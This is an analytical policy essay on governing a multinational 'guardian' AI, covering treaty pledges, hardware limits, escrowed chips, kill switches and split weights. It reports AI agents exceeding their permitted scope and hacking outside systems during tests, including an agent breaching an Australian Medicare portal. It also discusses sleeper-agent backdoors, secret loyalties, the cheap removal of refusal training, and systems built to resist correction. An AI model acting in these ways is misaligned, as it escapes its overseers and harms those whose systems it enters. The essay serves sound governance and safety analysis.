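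In the model, benefits worth 10 to the outsider would raise the chance of domination it could tolerate from 20 to 27 per cent. But the benefits are also a promise, which the coalition could break once it no longer feared an attack. They are more useful as a source of warning, because a government that receives AI services every month will notice when they stop, and can react to that more easily than to a change of intentions in Washington.

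Making the sovereignty pledge conditional could backfire. A country that refuses to stop training frontier models loses both its trade in AI products and the pledge to respect its sovereignty. China is the country most likely to refuse, and it would have less reassurance than Chile, which poses no threat. It would make more sense to promise every state that the guardian will not be used to conquer it, and to make only the trade and the shares conditional. The coalition would lose a little leverage, but its most dangerous outsider would have less reason to attack.

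### Letting rivals buy in

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes a different kind of stake. One or more ordinary companies would develop AGI, and people and governments worldwide, including rivals, could buy shares, with each country perhaps limited to 20 per cent. The host government would regulate the companies and promise not to nationalise them. Rivals would share in the profits, and their richest and most powerful citizens would have a personal reason to oppose sabotage.

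His legal argument is that America protects property better than it keeps treaties. Congress can override a treaty by passing a later law, leaving the foreign government with no remedy in American courts. Foreign shareholders, by contrast, can sue under the Fifth Amendment, which requires compensation when the government takes property. One of his examples is the Treaty of Fort Laramie, which guaranteed the Black Hills of South Dakota to the Sioux in 1868. The army seized them within a decade, after prospectors found gold. In 1980 the Supreme Court awarded the Sioux about $100 million, which they have refused because they want the land.

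The case also shows a limit of property rights, since compensation a century late would not help a country that a guardian had subjugated. Property rights are also weakest in a crisis, when a rival would need them. Bostrom acknowledges that Washington has frozen foreign assets in emergencies. In the largest recent example, Western governments immobilised roughly $300 billion of Russian central bank reserves in 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine.

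Shares might not bring much influence either. In one example, he gives some shares one vote and others 1,000, and suggests reserving the 1,000-vote shares for founders and for citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. If 1 per cent of all shares carried 1,000 votes and the rest one each, a rival that owned 20 per cent of the company in one-vote shares would have less than 2 per cent of the votes.

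Bostrom argues that open ownership is fairer than an American government project, using the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 when everyone owns the same to 1 when one person owns everything. A project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else would score 0.96 worldwide, against perhaps 0.90 to 0.92 for shares as people own them today. A project owned equally by the citizens of Forethought's nine founding countries would score about 0.91. By this measure, share ownership is more equal than a purely American project but hardly more equal than a coalition, although shareholders would come from many more countries.

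He concedes that rivals might still build their own AI, because the host government could refuse to sell them the best products however many shares they held. He claims only that a stake would reduce the urgency or scale of their efforts. That seems right, and it suggests that foreign ownership does more to reassure commercial rivals than states that fear a military threat. A coalition could sell outsiders shares in the businesses that grew out of its AI, but it could hardly sell them votes on when the guardian uses force.

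### A deal before anyone has won

All these promises are easier to get from a government that does not yet know whether it will win. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper that MacAskill co-wrote, argues that the United States and China could agree now that whoever reaches superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Both should prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's power and resources to a 20 per cent chance at all of them, but once one of them has won, it has no reason to share.

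A guaranteed 20 per cent share and a one in five chance of everything are equal on average, so the argument depends on each extra slice being worth less than the one before. Suppose a government values a share at its square root. The guaranteed 20 per cent is then worth about 4.5, while the one in five chance is worth 2, the same as a guaranteed 4 per cent. A rival with the other four chances in five would accept any guaranteed share above 64 per cent, which leaves plenty of room for a bargain. That room shrinks as one side becomes more likely to win. At odds of 95 to 5, the leader would demand about 90 per cent.

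These preferences would also make the deal easier to keep. A winner that holds 80 per cent could seize the remaining 20, but on the same scale its satisfaction would rise only from 8.9 to 10, so a modest penalty might be enough to stop it. But a government that wants supremacy for its own sake would rather gamble than share, and it would break the deal if it won. Early deals therefore appeal most to the governments that outsiders have least reason to fear.

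*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that the total wealth available may depend on cooperation. If a careful transition produced ten times as much wealth as a reckless race, a fifth of it would be worth twice as much as everything the winner of the race could take. This should persuade a government that wants to be rich. But Bostrom notes that many actors care about their position relative to others, and growth cannot make two rivals each stronger than the other.

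The superpowers have made such a bargain before. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 barred every state from claiming the Moon, two and a half years before Americans landed there, when the Soviet Union might still have landed first. The United States kept its word, but this was easy because it had no pressing use for lunar territory.

In September 1944, ten months before the first atomic bomb test, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed at Hyde Park in New York to continue full cooperation on atomic energy after the war unless both governments agreed to end it. Roosevelt died in April 1945. The American copy went missing in his papers, apparently because a clerk thought "Tube Alloys", the British code name for the bomb project, had something to do with the navy. When Congress cut Britain off in 1946, most of its members had never heard of the agreement. Voters had not heard of it either, so members lost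 no support by breaking it. A later government would face consequences for breaking an early deal about a guardian only if the deal were public and legislatures had approved it.

The order of negotiations matters too. Forethought proposes that the democracies agree among themselves first and then invite China, which is quicker. But founding a coalition with most of the world's chips would itself show who was likely to win, so a coalition that wants a deal on equal terms should offer one to its rivals before it signs its own treaty.

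## Building limits into the guardian

The coalition can break a promise if it is willing to accept the consequences. Instead of relying on one, it could build the guardian so that nobody, including coalition members, could use it to conquer or disarm another country. Patell and Guest call such a step a foreclosure guarantee. Outsiders who were sure the guarantee worked would no longer need to judge the coalition's motives or worry about who wins the host state's next election.

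Such a guarantee could mean that the guardian lacks the skills to plan a disarming strike, or that it has them but is trained to refuse, whoever asks. Removing the skills suits a guardian badly, because finding a data centre behind a dam takes much the same skills as finding a hidden missile, and corrupting somebody's training run is a cyberattack. Most of the possible limits therefore rely on trained refusal or on controls outside the AI.

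### Four ways a limit can fail

Patell and Guest identify four obstacles. The first is that developers cannot yet make an AI reliably refuse a request. Events in 2026 support this. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their agents had exceeded their permitted scope and broken into outside organisations' systems during security tests the developers had designed. The companies had asked the agents to practise hacking and had set up some of the tests badly, so the incidents do not show that a model would ignore a rule against attacking a country. But a guardian would also have orders to break into computers, and its limits would mostly concern which ones. The agents broke this kind of limit in the tests.

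The second obstacle is secret systems. Outsiders have to believe that the guardian they know about is limited and that the coalition has no other AI of similar strength.

A third difficulty is that the guardian's inventions can have military uses. If the guardian designed a better underwater sensor to protect internet cables, a navy could use the same sensor to hunt submarines without further help from the guardian. A limit that covered such inventions would have to stop a lot of useful research.

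The fourth obstacle is passing the limit on to successors, since AI systems already help to develop the next generation. Patell and Guest suggest that a limited system could refuse to help build any successor without the same limit. But if each generation had a 95 per cent chance of passing the limit on intact, the limit would have only about a 60 per cent chance of surviving ten generations. Human engineers could also build an unlimited successor without the guardian's help.

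### A clause on sovereignty

The simplest limit is a clause in the model specification requiring the guardian to respect other countries' sovereignty. The United States has already pledged to respect sovereignty in the UN Charter and, to China, in the 1972 Shanghai Communiqué. Patell and Guest would support the clause with a public procedure for changing it, audits whenever anyone removed it, and tight control over who could use a model without it.

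A guardian could not follow such a clause literally, because shutting down the project at the dam would violate a country's sovereignty. The specification would need a shorter list of things the guardian must never do, however strong the evidence. The list might forbid overthrowing a government, taking territory or disabling a country's nuclear forces, but let the guardian disable computers training a banned system.

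An outsider could read this list in a few minutes, but would find it much harder to verify that the developers had trained the guardian to obey the list, that the training had worked, and that nobody had retrained the model since. Anyone who holds a model's weights can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse. The clause would therefore hinder an official who could only give the guardian orders, but do little to stop a government that controlled the weights.

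### An AI that follows treaties

Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025), in *Treaty-Following AI*, propose a more detailed version. Their AI agents would carry out a government's instructions but refuse any action that would break a named treaty. Before acting, an agent would look for relevant provisions, consider how a lawyer might interpret them and, where the text was unclear, consult other law or the rulings of a tribunal attached to the treaty. It would then estimate the chance that the action would breach the treaty, and refuse if that chance exceeded a limit, which the treaty might set.

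The limit would need to be low. If the guardian took 40 actions, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of being a breach, the chance of at least one breach would be 87 per cent.

Maas and Olasunkanmi are partly worried about agents that are loyal to a government but indifferent to law. Such an agent might break a treaty without orders because it judged that this would help its government. Other countries could not tell this apart from a deliberate violation, so even an honest government would struggle to prove its good faith. The agents also would not refuse illegal orders, leak them to newspapers or fear prosecution, as human officials sometimes do.

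Current models know a lot of international law. Researchers anonymously entered AI-written arguments in the 2025 Jessup competition, a mock trial for law students, and the arguments received average to superior scores, although the judges found the legal analysis weaker than the organisation. More worryingly, the legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis found that the models they tested could describe the correct method for establishing a rule of customary law, but had reached their own answers by a general search that included reports from non-profit groups. Outsiders who inspected the guardian's written reasoning might therefore read an account that had little to do with how it reached its decision. *Mind The Gap* (2026) also identifies a technical gap in the proposal, which assumes that an AI can reflect on a legal question and then refuse.

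A coalition must also choose which treaty its guardian follows. The UN Charter protects every country, but a guardian that obeyed the Charter's limits on force could not bomb the false smelter on the coalition's orders alone. A treaty among the members could permit the bombing, but it would not reassure the country with the dam unless outsiders helped to write it and to choose the tribunal. Outsiders would also have to check that every agent was still running with the agreed text, a problem that Maas and Olasunkanmi list as unsolved.

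### Chips that enforce the rules

Someone who retrains a model still has to run it on chips, so the limits could be built into the chips. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe AI chips that each have a second processor in a tamper-resistant case. This processor could prove to outsiders what the chip had been computing, or it could block computations that broke an agreed rule.

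They discuss two guarantees that such chips might support. Under a sovereignty guarantee, a country could keep its lead in AI but would promise not to develop technology that undermined other countries' nuclear deterrents, or not to deploy powerful new offensive weapons. Under a balance-of-power guarantee, it would give up much of that lead, perhaps by capping the size of its models, sharing its best ones, or letting rivals veto new training runs.

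A coalition would prefer the sovereignty guarantee, which would still let it have a guardian. Rivals would have reason to insist on the other because, as Aarne and Petrie point out, nobody can list in advance the inventions that might defeat a nuclear deterrent. By the time one appeared, a country that had settled for the sovereignty guarantee would be far behind and have little to bargain with. But giving China a veto over the guardian's training would make China almost a member of the coalition.

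Outsiders would also have to trust the chips. Cryptographers have long suspected that America's National Security Agency deliberately weakened an encryption standard, and a hidden flaw in a sealed chip might be harder to find. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival blocs design the device together, or that each bloc supply its own processor, with the device locking if the two disagree. Inspectors would watch the factories and take apart a random sample of the finished chips. If they took apart one in a thousand, they would have a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one of 1,000 sabotaged chips. If only one chip were sabotaged, they would almost certainly miss it, and that chip might be enough to copy a powerful model out of the protected system.

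The chips could report what they do, or they could enforce rules that change only when most participating countries sign the change. With enforcement, a country that secretly learnt how to disable the locks could break the rules while everyone else's chips still obeyed them. It could even refuse to sign the change that would release the others. Aarne and Petrie therefore think an agreement based on reporting would probably be more stable, because if one side stopped complying, the other could stop too.

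They support this with a simple model of two rivals. If winning the race is worth up to one and a half times as much as keeping the present balance, and breaking the agreement first gives up to a 75 per cent chance of winning, then even a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe may be enough to keep both sides in the agreement. The result depends on the rivals being fairly equal. In a cruder version that counts both defeat and catastrophe as zero, the risk needed to keep a side from breaking the agreement is about 11 per cent at those odds, but about 30 per cent for a coalition with a 95 per cent chance of winning. A coalition that already had a guardian would be closer to the second case, and if it broke the agreement, outsiders would gain little from being free to race too.

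### Computers held abroad

Escrow is a form of the deposit discussed above, held by a third party. Patell and Guest's most practical suggestion is to deposit computers. A coalition could place a large share of its AI chips in a country it does not control, such as India or Brazil, and use them over the internet. If the coalition attacked somebody, the country housing the chips could seize or destroy them.

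Money would be less suitable because the coalition would eventually want it back, and could wait until then to break its promise. Computers could stay abroad indefinitely because the coalition would be using them the whole time. Patell and Guest also suggest depositing things that AI could not make more plentiful, such as treasured historical artefacts, but a government about to dominate the world seems unlikely to hold back for fear of losing them.

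The escrow becomes less useful as the coalition builds more computers at home. Suppose half of its computers are abroad and its capacity at home doubles every year. The share abroad falls to a third after one year and a fifth after two, unless the coalition keeps sending more computers abroad. Outsiders would have to count all the coalition's computers, not just those in escrow. A coalition with a powerful guardian might also try to take the escrowed computers back by force. The country holding them could destroy them at the first sign of an attack, so the coalition would have to hit its victim and the escrow site at the same moment, which is harder than attacking the victim alone.

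The coalition would also need to watch the country holding the chips. That country might try to steal the weights running on them, or threaten to seize the chips over an unrelated trade dispute. The coalition would want enough computing capacity at home to keep the guardian running if the chips were seized, but the more it kept there, the less it would lose by breaking its promise.

### Weapons that fire only in defence

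The engineer Eric Drexler proposed "active shields" in *Engines of Creation* (1986). His example was a space-based system that could detect a thousand missiles taking off, judge that this looked like an attempted first strike, and destroy them. Because it would fire only at huge flights of missiles, its owner could not use it to attack anyone or to blockade space.

A shield can still help an attacker, because a country that could stop every missile fired at it could strike first without fearing retaliation. The superpowers limited missile defences in 1972 largely for that reason. Drexler proposed making the system unable to tell one side's missiles from the other's. That would remove the advantage, but the coalition's members would have to give up their own nuclear deterrents, since the shield would shoot down their missiles too.

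Patell and Guest set three requirements for such weapons to reassure anyone. Outsiders must be sure that the weapons are shields and that the owner is not building replacements without the limit. Shields must make up most of the owner's arsenal, since otherwise it could attack with the rest. The owner must not be able to release the weapons by faking an attack on itself, and an enemy must not be able to keep them locked by hiding a real attack. Governments might also bargain for conditions they secretly know how to fake.

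Simpler limits are harder to fool. A missile that disables itself when it enters a particular country only has to detect its location, whereas a shield has to determine who started a war. Nuclear weapons already have locks that prevent unauthorised firing, but these restrain individual officers, not the government.

A guardian made only of active shields would suit the pure defence pact described earlier, but it could do nothing about the dam. The coalition could add a second trigger for banned training, but that would require a judgement like the 80 per cent estimate, which is much easier to manipulate than a count of missiles.

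### Automatic penalties

A coalition could also set up a penalty that would take effect automatically if it attacked. Patell and Guest give the example of a switch that would cut the power to important military data centres if sensors detected a first strike by the data centres' owner. Governments would have to agree on how long the penalty would last and whether it would fade over time.

The nearest precedent is the snapback in Security Council Resolution 2231 of 2015, which lifted UN sanctions on Iran in return for limits on its nuclear programme. If a party to the nuclear deal complained of serious violations, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. This reversed the usual effect of the veto, because a permanent member could bring the sanctions back by vetoing the resolution to keep them lifted.

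The snapback worked as designed only up to a point. In 2020, two years after leaving the deal, the United States tried to use it, and most of the Council answered that the country no longer had the right to. Britain, France and Germany triggered it in August 2025, and the sanctions legally returned a month later. Russia and China, two of the countries best able to help Iran, had tried to delay the sanctions and then declared their return invalid. The snapback also punished a fairly weak country that had no vote in the Council. A penalty on a coalition with a guardian would have to work against the strongest party, whose engineers could look for the switch and disconnect it before attacking anyone.

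False alarms are another danger. If the sensors had a one in a thousand chance each day of wrongly reporting a first strike, they would shut the guardian down at least once in about 31 per cent of years. An outsider with a secret project would have a strong reason to cause such an alarm. If the coalition could cancel the shutdown, it could correct a false alarm, but it could also cancel the shutdown after a real attack. A shutdown that ended automatically after a week might be a tolerable compromise, though a guardian might need less than a week to win a war.

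### What outsiders can check in 2026

Each of these devices also depends on outsiders knowing that the coalition has no second, unlimited system. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) reviewed eight proposals for controlling AI hardware and divided the task into monitoring known chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones. They expect the first two to be technically manageable, since inspectors at a known site can watch the chips or, in the worst case, confirm that the power is off, and new chips come from a handful of factories. Verification is weakest when it comes to finding hidden chips.

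The research group Epoch AI has traced nearly 16 million of the world's roughly 20 million advanced AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. Satellites can reliably spot a data centre that uses more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, by its cooling equipment. In the one analysis Koopmanschap and Barten rely on, a computer program identified every site above that size and missed all four smaller ones. These results assume that nobody is hiding anything. If a government were hiding a site, they say, nobody could rule out one with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although the larger sizes would be difficult to conceal.

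An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. A hidden site running 100,000 of them at 40 per cent of capacity could reach Forethought's limit of 10²⁷ operations in less than ten months. A site with 10,000 could repeat the training of GPT-4 in about two months. Running an already trained copy of the guardian with its limits removed would take far less computing than training it.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) addresses the easier problem of monitoring known sites. Its method records the traffic between a data centre's computers and the outside world at the point where they connect. This gives inspectors evidence of what the computers are doing without requiring both sides to trust the same processor. The method does not cover undeclared computers.

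Outsiders would also need to inspect the coalition's most powerful members, including their armed forces. Koopmanschap and Barten do not consider how the United States and China would check each other, or legal and political resistance. Scher and colleagues are more confident that governments can track chips and verify their use, but accept that armies and intelligence agencies may not want monitors in their data centres. Under their draft, each council member would arrange a way for inspectors to get the information they need from these sites. Outsiders who fear a coalition guardian would most need to inspect military data centres, which would probably be the last to admit inspectors.

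### When nobody can undo a mistake

The coalition cannot correct a limit that it cannot remove. Suppose the members permanently define a banned system as one built with at least 10²⁷ operations, and five years later better methods let someone build an equally dangerous one with 10²⁵. The guardian would not stop it. If the definition were instead too broad, the guardian could shut down hospitals' computers for years.

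Patell and Guest see a deeper problem with limits designed to pass from one generation of AI to the next. Researchers generally want to be able to change an AI's goals so they can repair one that turns out to be dangerous. A system built to resist changes to its limits would have to resist some of those repairs. The same technique could lock in a malicious rule as firmly as a good one, and whoever wrote the first version might use it to keep power long after losing office.

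Sharing control over changes is safer than allowing no changes. Under Aarne and Petrie's scheme, participating countries can update the rules on the chips if all or most of them sign, and the chips might always permit a small amount of computing, so that no government could switch off everyone's chips. A guardian could also have different procedures for different changes, so that the coalition could tighten a limit on the guardian at once but loosen one only after a year's public notice and with the consent of several outsiders. This would slow some urgent repairs. If a flaw in the specification let a dangerous project escape detection, an outsider friendly to that project could block the repair by refusing consent. An exception that expired after 30 days would reduce the harm, but the coalition could abuse it during that time.

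### Readiness and strength

The ratings below are judgements, because nobody has tried any of these devices on a system like a guardian.

| Device | How ready it is | How well it would hold against a determined coalition |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty clause | Usable now | Poorly, since whoever has the weights can retrain the model |
| Treaty-following AI | Partly usable now, with unreliable legal reasoning | Poorly, for the same reason, though an independent tribunal would make violations more obvious |
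| Chips that report or enforce | Several years away | Fairly well on known chips, not at all on secret ones |
| Computers in escrow | Technically possible now, politically unlikely | Fairly well at first, then less as capacity at home grows |
| Active shields | Simple geographical locks are feasible, reliable judgement of who attacked is not | Well, if the coalition has few other weapons |
| Automatic penalties | Legal versions exist, physical ones do not | Fairly well, if the switch is out of the coalition's reach |

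The devices that are ready are the easiest to defeat. A coalition willing to spend enough could get around all six by building a second system in secret, but outsiders might notice before it was finished. If the second system took a year to build and foreign spies found it after three months, outsiders would have nine months to protest, prepare or attack.

Imperfect devices can still prevent a war, as imperfect promises can. The outsider in the earlier example saw a 24 per cent chance of being dominated and would tolerate 20, so a device that stopped one attempt in five would be enough. The clause and the escrow together might achieve that. Neither requires an invention, and the coalition could offer both before the guardian existed.

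Special chips would take longer, so governments that want them would have to start work on them first. If the coalition filled its data centres with ordinary chips while engineers were still designing the limited ones, it would later have to replace the ordinary chips or ask outsiders to trust millions of chips that had no limits.

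## Keeping one member from taking over the guardian

The promises and devices described so far bind the coalition as a whole. Redirection is when one member uses the guardian for its own advantage, against the agreed purpose. The host state is the most likely to try, because it has most of the computers and developers and commands the police who guard them. But any member with a complete copy of the weights and enough chips could redirect the guardian.

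### Four routes to redirection

The most direct way for a member to take over the guardian is to have soldiers occupy the data centres, send the foreign staff home and keep the guardian running under new orders. The other members would notice, but a government with sole control of a working guardian might not care.

A government could also act through the contractor. The companies that Forethought suggests hiring are American or American-owned, and Washington showed with its June order to Anthropic that it can cut foreigners off from such a company's models. If the partners' engineers accessed the guardian through one of these companies, a similar order could shut out eight of the nine founders in an afternoon.

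The contractor or the host might instead give the guardian a hidden loyalty. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, discusses this as one way a small group could use AI to seize power. Coups normally need the help of many soldiers and officials, some of whom may refuse, and AI that can do their work removes that check. The report concentrates on three dangers: AI workforces that openly obey one leader, AI systems that are secretly loyal to someone, and powerful capabilities that only a few people can use. It is mainly about coups within one country, but all three dangers apply to a coalition, with the host's government in place of the plotters.

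A secretly loyal guardian would follow its specification in every test but serve one member when it mattered. Nobody has shown this in a system as capable as a guardian, but researchers have built weaker versions. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write safe computer code when told the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behavior. Davidson and colleagues add that a system with a secret loyalty might pass it on to the successors it helps to build.

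Partners could look for such a loyalty, but they would need more than permission to question the guardian. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Anthropic, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers gave a model a hidden goal and challenged four teams to find it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, failed. This was one small experiment, but it suggests that a member would need the weights and training records to do a proper audit.

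The last route is for the host to withhold information from the other members. The host might have a newer version of the guardian months before anyone else, or see the guardian's findings first and pass on only some of them. The other members would still vote, but based on what the host chose to tell them. This is probably the easiest route to excuse, since a host can nearly always claim to be checking its facts.

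### Splitting the weights

To guard against seizure, Forethought proposes that the project encrypt the weights and give each founder a piece of the key, if this proves feasible. Unlocking the weights would then require two-thirds of the founders. With nine founders that means six, so any four could block the other five.

A footnote in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter version of the same note, suggests Shamir's Secret Sharing, a technique from 1979. Suppose the key to the encrypted files is the number 7, and any two members together should be able to recover it. The designer picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line *y* = 7 + 3*x*. One member receives the point (1, 10), another (2, 13) and a third (3, 16). Any two points determine the line, and its value at *x* = 0 is the key. A member with only one point learns nothing about the key, because a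 line can be drawn from that point to any possible key. To require six members, the designer replaces the line with a curve that takes six points to determine. Real systems do the same with very large whole numbers.

If each of the nine founders held one piece and any six pieces could unlock the weights, the other eight could unlock them without the United States. Washington would be very unlikely to accept that. A designer could prevent it by making twelve pieces, giving the United States four and each other founder one, and requiring nine to unlock the weights. The United States would then need five partners, and the other eight together would be one piece short. Any four of those eight could still block an unlocking by withholding their pieces.

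The larger weakness is that the weights must be unlocked while the guardian runs. Once six governments have supplied their pieces of the key to start it, a working copy sits in the computers' memory, and someone who seized the building might extract it. The note does not explain how often the founders would have to unlock the weights again, or who would hold them during training, when the contractor's engineers need them in usable form. If the contractor kept a private copy at that stage, splitting the key would be pointless. The treaty would also have to specify how to create the key, because anyone who had seen the whole key could unlock the weights without the pieces.

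The tamper-resistant chips discussed above might keep the working copy sealed. The coalition could instead divide the model between two countries, so that neither ever has all of it. An AI model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token has to pass through the whole model. If half the model were in Virginia and half in the Netherlands, every token would need a round trip across the Atlantic, which takes about 80 milliseconds. That limits each line of reasoning to about 12 tokens a second, which could be fast enough for examining satellite pictures but probably not for stopping a cyberattack. Either country could also stop the guardian by unplugging its half, and an outsider would need to disable only one half to do the same.

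### Kill switches

To guard against the United States defecting, Forethought would also fit the data centres with kill switches that the leaders of every founding country could use. It does not specify whether one leader could act alone, which is an important omission.

Suppose each founder has a 5 per cent chance each year of using its switch without good reason, because of panic, blackmail or a trade quarrel. The chance of at least one needless shutdown a year is 37 per cent if any founder can shut the guardian down alone, but below 0.1 per cent if four must agree.

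Suppose one member redirects the guardian, and each of the other eight has a 70 per cent chance of finding out and acting in time. A switch that any one of them can use will almost certainly stop the takeover, and a switch that needs four of them will stop it 94 per cent of the time. If the culprit hides what it is doing, so that each partner has only a 30 per cent chance of reacting in time, the single-member switch still works 94 per cent of the time, but the four-member switch works only 19 per cent of the time.

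A coalition could combine the two. One leader could pause the guardian for a day, perhaps no more than once a month, and four could extend the pause. A day would be enough for the worried government to show the others its evidence, though a hidden project that knew about the pause could also use that time.

A host that occupied a data centre could cut the cable to a kill switch. Engineers could instead design the chips to stop unless they receive a fresh coded permission from the founders every few hours. Cutting the cable would then shut the guardian down.

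The footnotes in Forethought acknowledge that the United States might not accept kill switches. They describe a milder version, suggested by Finnveden, in which each founder owns a fixed fraction of the chips and can destroy its own chips if it thinks others are breaking the agreement. If the United States owned half and went rogue, its partners could destroy the other half, but it would still have a working guardian. A government about to gain sole control of the guardian might think that punishment worth accepting.

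### Half the computers abroad

The eight other founders would host half of the project's computers, or about 6 per cent each on average. If the United States seized its half, the others could match it only if all eight stayed together. If two of them stayed neutral, the other six would have 37.5 per cent against 50. These shares leave out computers owned by American companies, which a president might requisition.

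The foreign half would be most useful if the partners could restart the guardian on it. Six of them could do so if each held one piece of the weights, but not under the twelve-piece scheme. That scheme protects the United States from its partners, but it also stops them from running a guardian of their own after an American takeover. The founders would have to decide which danger they feared more.

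A government does have some power over a site on its territory. In July 2016, after a failed coup, the Turkish authorities cut the mains electricity to Incirlik, an air base where the United States is widely believed to store nuclear bombs, and the base ran on generators for about a week. The bombs stayed under American control throughout. A partner could put similar pressure on the project's computers in its own territory, but not on those in Virginia.

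### Who can change the safeguards

The main text of the note includes the kill switches and the split weights, but the draft treaty at the end keeps only the division of the computers. The draft also omits the rule that six founders must agree to major decisions, so the United States could make them alone if it had two-thirds of the votes. Companies have no votes, so if they bought the whole 23 per cent on offer, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77, or 67.5 per cent of the votes. Governments could prevent this by buying slightly more than 1 per cent between them. But the project would sell these shares in stages, so unless the treaty provides otherwise, the United States would already have 67.5 per cent of the votes when the project opened, before any of the shares were sold.

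Forethought would give board seats to countries with more than 1 per cent of the investment, which makes it unclear whether the 10 per cent of shares reserved for countries in good standing would carry votes. If they don't, the American share of the vote on the first day would be 52 of 67, or 78 per cent, and other governments would have to buy more than 11 of the 23 per cent to bring it below two-thirds. Some founders might also miss out on a seat, since New Zealand would have only about 0.2 per cent if the eight divided their 15 per cent according to the size of their economies.

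Major decisions include amending the treaty and setting constraints on the model specification. Forethought gives the example of a constraint that the AI should not be loyal to any single country or person. If the United States held two-thirds of the votes, it could repeal this constraint. The founders' rule would prevent this, as would a clause requiring the consent of at least six founders to amend the safeguards.

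### Britain's veto over the bomb

The Quebec Agreement gave Britain a veto over American use of the atomic bomb. On 4 July 1945, twelve days before the first test, Britain formally agreed to the bomb's use against Japan. Nobody in London seriously considered refusing, so we don't know what a refusal would have achieved.

Britain had already lost most of its bargaining power. President Roosevelt proposed pooling the two countries' atomic research in late 1941, when Britain was ahead, and the British responded coolly. By July 1942 Sir John Anderson, the minister responsible, was warning Churchill that Britain's early lead was a dwindling asset and that it should arrange a merger while it still had something to offer. The Americans built the factories on their own soil, and after the war Britain had no bombs, no plutonium and little of the knowledge needed to produce it on a large scale.

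In August 1946 President Truman signed the McMahon Act, which barred Americans from sharing atomic secrets with any foreign country. Most members of Congress did not know what Roosevelt had promised Britain, so the act was not a plot to cheat it. Redirection can therefore happen without bad intent, if a legislature passes a sensible-looking law about national secrets without knowing what the government owes its allies. When senior members of Congress learned in 1947 that Britain had a veto over American bombs, they were appalled. Britain gave up the veto in January 1948 in return for a limited exchange of information. Britain had some leverage in the talks because Washington also wanted uranium from the Belgian Congo, to which Britain had a joint claim.

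The United States resumed full nuclear cooperation with Britain only in 1958, after Britain tested an atomic bomb in 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in 1957, and after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite. Britain had a good legal claim to cooperation, but it was shut out for twelve years and got back in largely by building the weapon itself. A member shut out of a guardian would probably not have twelve years to get back in, and the guardian's ban would forbid it to build its own.

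The founding states in Forethought's proposal would have one advantage over Britain, since they would hold pieces of the guardian's weights as well as a promise. Britain's experience is a reason to give other countries their pieces before the guardian is finished.

### Two keys

Physical control has worked better than Britain's veto. Between 1958 and 1963 the United States stationed 60 Thor nuclear missiles in Britain under a two-key system. Launching a missile required a British officer's key, and arming its warhead required an American officer's key, so neither government could fire an armed missile alone. NATO allies had similar arrangements for other American weapons.

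The Thor system covered only the 60 missiles. In 1960 the United States had more than 18,000 other nuclear weapons, and Britain had no key to those. Similarly, a founder's key to the guardian would be of little use if the host had a second copy that needed no key.

The protection the keys gave also depended on who could overpower whom. Members of Congress who toured NATO bases in late 1960 found allied aircraft loaded with American bombs and guarded by a single American sentry with a rifle. They doubted that he could stop the pilots from taking off. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered electronic locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe. A Dutch inspector at a data centre in Virginia would be in the sentry's position, so a coalition should rely more on locks built into the machines than on inspectors.

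Allies sometimes decline a key because it is expensive. Britain could have had a second key to the American cruise missiles that arrived there in 1983 if it had bought the missiles and launchers. Margaret Thatcher's government relied instead on an understanding from the early 1950s that using American bases in Britain in an emergency would be a matter for "joint decision". Smaller founders might make the same choice about the guardian if a share in its computers cost them tens of billions of dollars.

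### How Australia found out

A switch or key is no use to a member that doesn't know anything has happened. Australia, one of the nine founders in Forethought's plan, was notified late of a minor but well-documented incident in 2026, though it didn't involve a government redirecting an AI. OpenAI was testing an internal agent, which it had asked to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurer. It retrieved some data that was not public, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages tabled in parliament. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

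News of the incident took 92 days to reach the prime minister's office. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, while reviewing past training and test runs. OpenAI waited 29 days, until 10 September, to email an address where the public can report security flaws. Government staff did not see the email for a day and a half, and the information took nine days in all to reach the prime minister's office.

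Australia could not make up for the late notice by itself because its own systems had missed the breach. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said an investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email. That meeting did not help either. The company's security team had known about the breach for weeks by then, though Altman may not have.

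OpenAI said it spent the time between discovery and notice "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. A host government could give its partners the same reason, often truthfully. OpenAI later apologised for its handling of the response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary hearing in October that it is "better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). He said the company would now notify those affected immediately and was reviewing tests back to November 2025.

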